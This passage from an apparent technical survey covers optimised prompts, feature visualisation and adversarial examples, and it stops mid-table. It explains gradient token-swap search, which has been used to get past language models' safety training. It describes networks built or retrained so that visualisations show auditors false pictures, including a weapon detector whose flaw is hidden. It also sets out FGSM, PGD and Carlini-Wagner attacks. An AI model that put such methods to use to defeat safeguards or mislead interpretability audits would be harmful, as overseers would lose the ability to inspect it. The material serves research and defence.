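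Running a forward pass for each of the top few candidates catches the first mistake. If the search tests the top two, it rejects blue and keeps red, but it never tries green. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) works this way. It adds a few "trigger" tokens to every input, uses the gradient to shortlist 10 or 100 replacements for one of them, tests each on a fresh batch of examples and keeps the best. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, instead restricts the search to a small neighbourhood of tokens, where the estimate is more accurate. In the example, this would exclude both blue and green.

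The best trigger for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With those words after each film review, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a sensible hand-written prompt. Five tokens can hold only about 80 bits of information, so nearly all of the model's ability to classify reviews must have come from its earlier training. The words themselves don't help to explain why they bring out this ability. Such prompts also have less practical appeal now. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the original aim of replacing hand-written prompts "somewhat obsolete", since newer models respond well to ordinary language.

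Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the ranking is in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When they instead drew candidates from the model's own predictions for the next word, many helpful tokens had poor estimates, and those at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is therefore useful mainly because it occasionally finds an excellent swap, but a search that relies on it alone will miss many helpful ones. Researchers have used this kind of search to find inputs that get past a model's safety training.

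### Fluent dreaming

Thompson and colleagues turned swap search into a form of feature visualisation for text, which they call dreaming. A prompt optimised only to excite a neuron comes out as gibberish, much as an unconstrained image comes out as noise. Their remedy is a penalty on improbable text, which does the job that the image regularisers do for pixels. For a prompt t of n tokens they maximise

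f(t) − λ·C(t), with C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log m(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Here f is the activation, and m is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. C is the cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the text is per token, and its exponential is the perplexity. A larger λ gives more fluent prompts but weaker activations.

The best λ varies from feature to feature, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10.

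1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Backpropagate through each prompt and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, change one token in each copy to one from the shortlist, and run all 256 copies.
4. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest objective.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, throw away all the prompts but one, which helps the search out of local optima.

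The results show a steep trade-off between a prompt's readability and its effect on the model. One objective was to make Pythia-12B, an open language model, predict "dog" as the next word without "dog" appearing in the prompt. A fairly readable fragment ending in "those that can quickly startle your", with a perplexity of 91, gave "dog" a raw score 0.97 higher than that of the next most likely word. A string of broken words and brackets, with a perplexity of 18,840, increased the difference to 4.62.

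The most informative case was a neuron in layer 10 that responds strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Prompts produced with EPO showed that it also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations such as "example f.ie." that hardly anyone would write. Thompson and colleagues take these combinations as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. However, this description holds only for activations above about 5. Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron more weakly, and a method that searches for maxima misses them. A neuron in layer 3 was harder to describe, because even its strongest prompts mixed numbered list items, words for components and the word "depending".

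The usual alternative is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for the "example" neuron with the 64 strongest passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a collection of training text. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for passages of that length, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. For random directions in the model's activations, EPO clearly did better without a limit on cross-entropy, but passages from a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to stay below 6, roughly the edge of normal text. EPO therefore seems most useful for finding rare triggers and odd inputs, or for examining a few features without scanning a whole corpus.

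EPO is also unreliable from one run to the next. Over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. This is partly because EPO changes one token at a time. If a useful word consists of two tokens, inserting either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not activate the neuron at all, so the search never reaches the whole word.

### Later tests of fluency

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, address this by adding a second model. In one version, every 15 rounds they freeze the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and some others chosen at random, and let a diffusion language model rewrite the rest, so several words can change together. They tested 205 features from sparse autoencoders. This version beat plain EPO on 60% of the features, and plain EPO beat the strongest dataset passages on 95%. That result is much better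 than the one for random directions, but Graham and colleagues accept a cross-entropy of up to 9, which allows a lot of text that few people would call fluent.

Some of the optimised prompts corrected descriptions of features. The dataset passages for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimised prompts about famous people of the past activated it more strongly. Another task was to rewrite one sentence of a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that economists would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which made "rash" more likely through its medical meaning. A fluency penalty does not rule out such shortcuts, because a grammatical sentence could exploit the same double meaning.

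Cardoso and colleagues question whether the penalty helps. Adding it to plain swap search lowered activations on a set of 50 difficult features. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from "no discernible pattern" to an obvious match with the dataset examples, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Even without the penalty, stronger activation correlated with better ratings (0.645), and prompts that beat the best dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable. Their method, ADAPT, combines gradient swaps with the model's own suggestions and keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. It beat plain swap search on 70% of 486 features and received higher ratings.

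This is decent evidence against treating fluency as a requirement, at least for sparse-autoencoder features, which usually have one main meaning. But the raters could see each feature's explanation and dataset examples, and recognising a known pattern in a garbled prompt is easier than working out an unknown one.

### Prompt waywardness

For soft prompts, the obvious way to get an explanation is to replace each vector with its nearest token and read the result. Khashabi and colleagues tested how much that text can be trusted. They chose a target text with no connection to the task, started the soft prompt at that text's embeddings, and minimised

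task loss + γ·(squared distance from the target text's embeddings) / (number of tokens).

They did this with γ = 0.01 for five classification tasks and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. For film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the nearest tokens had a 98% word overlap with the target text. The nearest tokens of one soft prompt, which sorted news by topic with 89% accuracy, formed an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. Another soft prompt rated film reviews on a five-point scale about as well as an unconstrained prompt, and its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

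Khashabi and colleagues also tried target texts that correctly described the task. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5%, the same as with irrelevant texts. The effect was weaker for four-token prompts, which were too short to both resemble the target text and perform the task well. It was stronger in larger models, where the drop in accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest.

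The explanation is mostly geometrical. Each token is surrounded by a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other token, and a deep network can respond very differently to different points in that region. In the four-token example, (1, 0.2) is nearest to grey by ordinary distance, yet its loss is 36% lower. A soft prompt has many vectors, each with hundreds of numbers to adjust. Adversarial images rely on the same sensitivity.

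### Reading an optimised prompt as an explanation

The experiment proves that a sensible-looking list of nearest words is no evidence about what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so not every soft prompt necessarily has misleading neighbours. They imagine a company that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority, while showing its customers the prompt's harmless nearest words.

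We can check a soft prompt's nearest words directly by feeding them back into the model and measuring how well it performs. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and found that replacing each trained vector with its nearest token or image patch kept most of the improvement. When the query didn't name the object to be found, the nearest patches showed that object. Waywardness is therefore possible but not inevitable, so each soft prompt needs its own test.

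Prompts made of real tokens pass this test automatically, since the text is exactly what the model received, but they may still be unreadable. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) calls these two properties faithfulness and scrutability, and argues that neither soft nor discrete optimised prompts are scrutable unless the training explicitly rewards it. A model can also process two prompts differently even when it produces similar outputs. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-generated prompts activate different neurons from natural ones. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), simple classifiers could use the model's internal activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, although both led to similar outputs. An optimised prompt shows that some input produces a behaviour, but it may be a poor guide to how ordinary text produces it.

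More recent work uses a language model to describe the soft prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduced InSPEcT, which copies the model's internal activations for a soft prompt into a second prompt that asks for a description of the task. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that InSPEcT depends heavily on which pair of layers it uses and that most choices give nonsense. They instead trained a translator on thousands of soft prompts paired with descriptions of their tasks. For a soft prompt that sorted sentences about five musical instruments, the translator named all five but added a harp, a cello and a banjo. When used as prompts, its descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

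This improves on using the nearest words, but the translator learned from descriptions of what each soft prompt was supposed to do. If the soft prompt in the hiring example had been labelled "rank applicants by merit", this training would reward the translator for repeating the label.

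## Checking whether a feature visualisation can be trusted

A feature visualisation, like an optimised prompt, proves that some input excites a unit strongly. People who make one usually want to know more than that, so three questions need separate answers:

- Does the image excite the unit?
- Does it help a person predict what else excites the unit?
- Does it reflect how the unit behaves on natural images?

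A single forward pass shows whether the image excites the unit. It nearly always does, because the optimiser changed the image to increase the unit's activation. Testing whether the image helps people predict anything requires an experiment with people. Even a helpful image may excite the unit through parts of the network that photographs barely activate, and the only way to detect this is to examine the inside of the network.

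### Predicting which photographs excite a unit

In the usual experiment, a person studies images that excite a unit and then guesses which of two new photographs excites it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this experiment on channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Each participant saw nine images that excite the channel most and nine that excite it least. The images were either visualisations made by Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet.

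Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations, where guessing gives 50%. With photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, they scored 92%, answered almost four seconds faster and felt more confident. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 91% with photographs but only 72% with visualisations. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on channels that Olah and colleagues had selected as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

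The test images are photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage over visualisations. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation of a unit is meant to explain its behaviour on natural inputs. That is reasonable for a classifier that will only ever receive photographs. But their test gives a visualisation little credit for separating a cause from its usual surroundings, which is the advantage Olah and colleagues had claimed: "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." Dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two excites a unit, whereas an optimised image might contain only the eyes.

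Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

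The 250 crowdworkers worked in five groups of fifty. Those who saw visualisations were right 67% of the time, and those who saw no explanatory images were right 60% of the time. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred except at the most important patch, and all scored 66% or 67%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Some rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer part of the picture.

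Visualisations therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The squares all had the same size and shape, so they often covered more or less than the part of the image that mattered, which limited how well anyone could do. The experiment is good evidence against a large causal advantage, but it could have missed a small one.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

A network larger than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, might have units with clearer meanings because it can divide the work among more of them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs with more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine networks. The networks had 7 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about a million to 400 million images.

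No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants who saw photographs scored about 80% for every network, and visualisations were less helpful in all nine. Visualisations also tended to become less helpful as the networks became more accurate. The visualisation method may partly explain this decline, since researchers had tuned most of its settings on GoogLeNet, and the Fourier method is known to do badly on newer networks. The results with photographs don't depend on that method, and they show no improvement with size either. However, the range of sizes was modest, given that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights already existed in 2023. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its visualisations significantly more helpful, though still less so than photographs.

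The same researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the two test photographs, which had been the ones in ImageNet that excited the unit most and least, with less extreme ones from the 99th percentile at each end. Accuracy fell almost to chance with visualisations and also fell sharply with photographs. A unit's activations formed one smooth distribution with no separate group at the top, so the less extreme photographs probably don't excite it for a different reason. The participants seem to have learned to recognise little beyond a unit's most extreme cases. Similarly, Thompson and colleagues' description of their "example" neuron only worked for strong activations.

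Researchers have tested newer methods in other ways. In a user study, Görgün and colleagues showed people visualisations paired with target words. People rated the images from VITAL as more interpretable than those from earlier methods, with especially large gains for classes such as "hamburger" and "grand piano". *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes automatic scores that measure how closely an image resembles photographs of its class and whether it transfers to other networks, but warns that none of these scores is sufficient alone. An image can do well on all these tests by looking like its class, so they do not replace asking people to predict activations.

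Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Because testing people is so expensive, researchers have started to automate the work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model writes a description of a unit and a separate stage verifies it. If that stage uses only the strongest activations, a description can pass for the same reason that people did well on the easy version of the task.

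### Altering a network to show a false picture

The human experiments used ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks that behave normally on photographs but give false visualisations.

Their first method adds a small circuit. Suppose that one unit detects doughnuts, with activation d, and another detects feathers, with activation f. An extra classifier outputs z = 1 if the input is a photograph and z = 0 if it comes from a visualisation run. With a constant k larger than either activation, the deceptive unit computes

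a = ReLU(d − kz) + ReLU(f + kz − k).

Suppose k = 100 and the input is a photograph of a feather, with d = 1 and f = 8. The first term is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and the second is ReLU(8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so the unit behaves like the feather detector. During visualisation z is 0, so the second term becomes ReLU(f − 100) = 0 and only d is left. The gradient comes entirely from the doughnut detector, so the optimiser draws a doughnut.

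The extra classifier can easily tell a visualisation run from a photograph, because the run starts from noise and never looks like a photograph. It classified 99.5% of new images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every class unit in GoogLeNet the visualisation of some other class, the network's accuracy only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made units display the Mona Lisa.

A different method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a term with a large negative bias, which keeps it at zero in the normal range of activations and lets it switch on only above that range. When they did this for one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, all 512 units in the layer gave almost the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

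Someone who examined the architecture might notice the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid this by retraining the existing weights. They choose a target picture qᵗ and consider the region between it and the noise from which visualisations normally start. Inside this region, they train the unit's activation to follow

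φ(q) = C − (γ/2)‖qᵗ − q‖²,

where q is the current image, C is a constant and γ sets the strength of the pull. The gradient of φ is γ(qᵗ − q), which points straight at the target. Each ascent step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ, so if εγ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Another term in the training loss penalises any change in the network's activations on ordinary images. The proof that this works covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also succeeded in experiments with random transformations and the Adam optimiser.

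One experiment altered ResNet-50 so that visualising its "wolf spider" unit produced images of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The images had the dog's eyes, spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still distinguished wolf spiders from everything else. The attack became easier as networks grew. In a series of small classifiers, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

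In another experiment, Bareeva and colleagues deliberately trained a weapon detector to misclassify assault rifles as harmless. A visualisation of the relevant feature showed a rifle, which would have helped an auditor find the flaw. After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin, although the detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognised 98% of other weapons.

The photographs that activate the feature most revealed the attack. About 91 of the top 100 for the rifle feature were the same before and after it, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 stayed the same, although the top photograph afterwards was of a Dalmatian. The overlap is partly by design, since the attack is meant to preserve activations on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work in which other researchers changed a unit's top photographs without changing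 its visualisation.

### Comparing the paths of photographs and visualisations

Few developers are likely to sabotage their own visualisations, but the altered networks suggest a test for ordinary networks. In the altered networks, visualisations and photographs activate the same unit through different paths in the network. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this difference in an unaltered GoogLeNet.

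They used units in the last layer, each of which is known to stand for one class. For every earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by two images using a rank correlation, which is high if the same units are relatively active in both cases. Let rₛ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_d the average for photographs of different classes, and r_v the average for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. The normalised similarity is

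s = (r_v − r_d) / (rₛ − r_d).

The score is 1 if the network processes a visualisation of a cat as it would another photograph of a cat, and 0 if the visualisation has no more in common with a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the result comes from ten random classes with ten visualisations each.

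Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would score badly, using two other collections of photographs, including one made up entirely of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object still produced much more similar activations than the visualisations did, so an ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the visualisations' poor scores.

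They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat too strong. They tested only one visualisation method and only the last layer of one network. Photographs of a class also share backgrounds and lighting as well as the object, and a good visualisation might leave out the background and lighting, so we shouldn't expect a score of 1. But a faithful visualisation of a cat should at least activate the units for fur and paws in the middle layers, so it is hard to see how it could score near 0 there.

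### What the maximum of a function can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better optimiser could solve the problem. They considered one that always finds the inputs with the highest and lowest possible activations, and asked whether someone who knew those two inputs and their activations could predict the unit's activation on any other input.

Knowing which inputs give a unit its lowest and highest activations may not help someone predict its activation on other inputs. Suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1, and both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The second climbs steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same guess for both units, so the guess is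 wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Guessing 0.5 every time, without looking at the visualisation, does just as well.

The general theorem gives the same bound on the prediction error, half the distance between the highest and lowest activation, for neural networks of any kind, even if the function is known to be made of straight pieces or never to decrease. Knowing the extremes does not even guarantee a correct prediction of which one an activation is closer to. If the function is known to be convex (curving only upwards), the bound falls to a quarter of the distance. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. A known and sufficiently low limit on how fast the activation can change also makes it possible to predict which extreme the activation is closer to.

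This is a worst-case result. For every unit that a person predicts correctly, there is another with the same extremes that the person would get wrong, but nobody knows how often training produces the misleading ones. Participants in the experiments were right more often than chance, so many real units must be fairly predictable from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence about which ones. Across 84 units of GoogLeNet, people did better on those where the first few gradient steps kept nearly the same direction (the rank correlation between the angle and human accuracy was −0.36).

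The theorem can also be extended to the photographs that activate a unit most, because we can infer little about the rest of a function from a few high points, even if they come from a dataset. Photographs are preferable because people predict the unit's responses better with them.

### Visualisations as a source of hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and described it as a building block to combine with other tools. They used such a combination to correct their own first reading of the dog's-head unit. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network and other evidence to confirm hypotheses drawn from them.

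This is a good defence, and none of the results above contradict it. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, as long as somebody tests it. But photographs also suggest hypotheses, more easily and apparently at least as well, and in the 2021 experiment people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one kind. Visualisations are most useful when they suggest something that the photographs don't, as the diagonal compositions did in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*.

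### A checking procedure

A researcher can check a visualisation by writing down what it suggests as a claim specific enough to turn out wrong, then trying to refute it. "This unit responds to fur texture, whatever the animal" is specific enough, while "this unit is about dogs" is too vague.

1. Repeat the visualisation from several random starts, with a diversity term if possible. This can rule out an accident of one run, or a description that covers only one of the things the unit responds to. It can't rule out manipulation. The false Dalmatian appeared consistently over 100 random starts, and the units that Geirhos and colleagues altered in ResNet-50 gave the same false picture even when the optimisation started from a photograph.

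2. Collect the natural images that excite the unit most, preferably from a dataset that the network's developer did not choose. If they show rifles and the visualisation shows a penguin, the visualisation is wrong about natural inputs. Agreement is reassuring, since a deceiver would have to falsify both, but it doesn't separate causes from companions. A unit that responds to grass will have many cows among its top photographs if the cows in the dataset all stand on grass.

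3. Look at mid-range activations. Take photographs from, say, the 99th, 95th, 85th and 50th percentiles, hide the activations, and ask someone to rank the photographs using only the written description. Success rules out the possibility that the description fits only the extreme cases, which is where most of the participants' apparent understanding broke down. A failure doesn't make the description useless, but it then applies only above some level of activation, and that level should be part of it.

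4. Compare the internal paths. For a class unit, calculate s at each layer from photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, use photographs that excite it strongly, and compare only the layers before it. A score near 0 in the middle layers means that the image excites the unit in a way that photographs don't. A high score rules out a completely separate route, but as Geirhos and colleagues point out, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to the grass.

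5. Intervene. Replace the fur in a photograph with smooth skin, leave the rest of the animal alone, and see whether the activation falls. Then add fur to something that isn't an animal. This is the best way to separate the grass from the cow. To find out what the unit does for the network, hold its activation at zero, or at its average, and measure which outputs change. If the network classifies furry animals as well as before, it doesn't depend on this unit to recognise them, however convincing the picture is. Other units may do the same job, though, so it is worth switching off similar ones together before concluding that the feature doesn't matter. Intervening on earlier units can also expose a false visualisation. In the doughnut circuit, setting the doughnut detector to zero removes the response to the visualisation and leaves the response to photographs of feathers exactly as it was.

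## Constructing adversarial examples and measuring robustness

An adversarial example has to stay close to one particular photograph, whereas an image in feature visualisation can move as far from ordinary photographs as the prior allows. Researchers use adversarial examples to measure a network's robust accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. A weak attack makes this percentage too high, and many published defences got good results because they were tested with weak attacks.

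### Goal, norm, budget and knowledge

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, which is harder. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are so similar that some mistakes, such as calling a German shepherd a Doberman, hardly matter.

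A norm measures the size of the change δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built an attack for each of the three common ones:

- L0 is the number of pixels changed.
- L2 is the ordinary length of the change, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each gives an L2 norm of 1 but an L∞ norm of 0.01. The budget ε is the largest norm allowed. The usual test for small photographs uses L∞ with ε = 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 8.

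The norm is a substitute for human judgement of whether the picture still shows the same thing. Carlini and Wagner accept that no norm matches human perception perfectly. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that a program can only search for inputs with a high loss, and that a person must judge whether such an input still looks normal.

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore backpropagate through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and consider this realistic, because an attacker without it can train a substitute network and attack that instead.

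### The fast gradient sign method

Let x be the image, y its correct label, L the loss and g the gradient of L with respect to x. For a small change δ to an image of d values, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best change is

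δ = ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one forward and one backward pass. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry because each input value has its own limit, and changing a value by less than its limit would gain nothing. Under an L2 budget, all the values share one limit, and the best change is εg/‖g‖₂, which moves the most influential values furthest. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

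Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered this much. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a simple linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why many tiny changes add up

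For a linear classifier the approximation above is exact, so we can calculate the effect of the attack by hand. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value of an image by a weight and adds the products to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attack changes every value by 1/255, which is one level of brightness.

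If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive, and the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs of the changes are random, each product is equally likely to be positive or negative, and most of them cancel. The average change in the score is zero. Its typical size is the standard deviation, which we get by adding the variances of the products and taking the square root:

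√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

With d values, the aligned changes add up to d times the size of one product, while changes with random signs typically add up to √d times that size. The ratio is √d, or about 388 here. To match the aligned attack with random signs, we would have to change every value by about 388 brightness levels, but the scale has only 256.

If the classifier turns its score s into a probability using 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a rise of 5.9 can take that probability from 5% to 95%, while a rise of 0.015 takes it only to about 5.07%. This is why Fleuret's 1,000 random changes did not alter the label, and why training on noisy images gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues added or subtracted ε at random from each pixel during training, the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. They thought this arithmetic explains why adversarial examples exist, but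 other researchers dispute that.

In a deep network the gradient g takes the place of the weights, but the linear estimate it gives is only accurate near the original image. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of its input space and changes slope at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more of these borders than a path in a random direction. The linear estimate is therefore less accurate in the FGSM direction than in a random one, which is a good reason to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

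### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small FGSM step and corrects any change that exceeds the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ)).

Here α is the step size, gₜ is the gradient at the current image, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, the projection clips each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ is the original value. For L2, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. The attack also keeps every value within the valid brightness range and usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

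The two-unit network from the background section shows what the extra steps gain. Its output is f = h₁ − 0.5·h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Suppose that f is the score of the correct class, so an attacker wants to lower it, starting from (1, 1) with ε = 1. One FGSM step goes to (0, 2), where f = −1. PGD with steps of 0.25 takes a different route:

| Step | Input | f |
|---|---|---|
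| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.75, 1.25) | −0.75 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 |
| 3 | (0.75, 1.75) | −1.25 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | −1.5 |

After two steps h₁ has reached zero, so lowering x₁ no longer helps, and the new gradient shows that raising both inputs would lower f. FGSM misses this because it uses only the gradient at (1, 1). The lowest value of f within the budget is −1.5, so PGD has found the best attack. A fifth step would go to (1.25, 2.25), which the projection cuts back to (1.25, 2). This raises f to −1.125, so the attacker should keep the best point found instead of the last one.

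Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017). The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is plausible for networks like theirs, but it assumes that the gradients are informative.

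### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD looks for a change that works within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner, like Szegedy and colleagues before them, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

with

f(x′) = max(the highest logit among the other classes − the logit of t, −κ).

If the target's logit is 3 and the highest of the others is 5, then f = 2. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and from then on the optimiser only has to make δ smaller. With κ = 4, the optimiser keeps reducing f until the target's logit is 4 higher than any other, so the network misclassifies the input more confidently.

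Three details make the attack work well. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the optimiser changes a new variable w and computes the image as ½(tanh(w) + 1). The constant c weights getting a wrong label against keeping the change small, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The attack then rounds the image to whole brightness levels. If rounding undoes a very small change, a further search adjusts single pixels until the attack works again.

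Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which most earlier work had used, and the best found adversarial examples with changes about a third as large. When an objective is based on probabilities, the size of its gradient varies greatly. In one measurement it averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough for the optimiser to make progress at the start is therefore far too large later on, when the size of the change has almost no effect on the optimiser's steps. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c works throughout.

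The attack is slow. In the comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. In an extreme case on ImageNet, they could change the network's label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of one brightness level.

### Adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, but each one took a lot of computation to produce. FGSM made this kind of training practical. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, their network's error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on unaltered digits fell slightly.

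Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget for one image x with label y. E is the average of this loss over the training data, and the outer minimum means finding the weights θ that make the average as small as possible. For each batch of images, training first holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on the pixels. It then holds the altered images fixed and takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this step, because it shows that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the gradient of the loss at the altered image that maximises it. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss still fell steadily in experiments. The same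 scheme can train a world model on altered states and actions.

The strength of the inner attack matters. With a large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues therefore used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The results for their larger network were:

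| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 95.2% |
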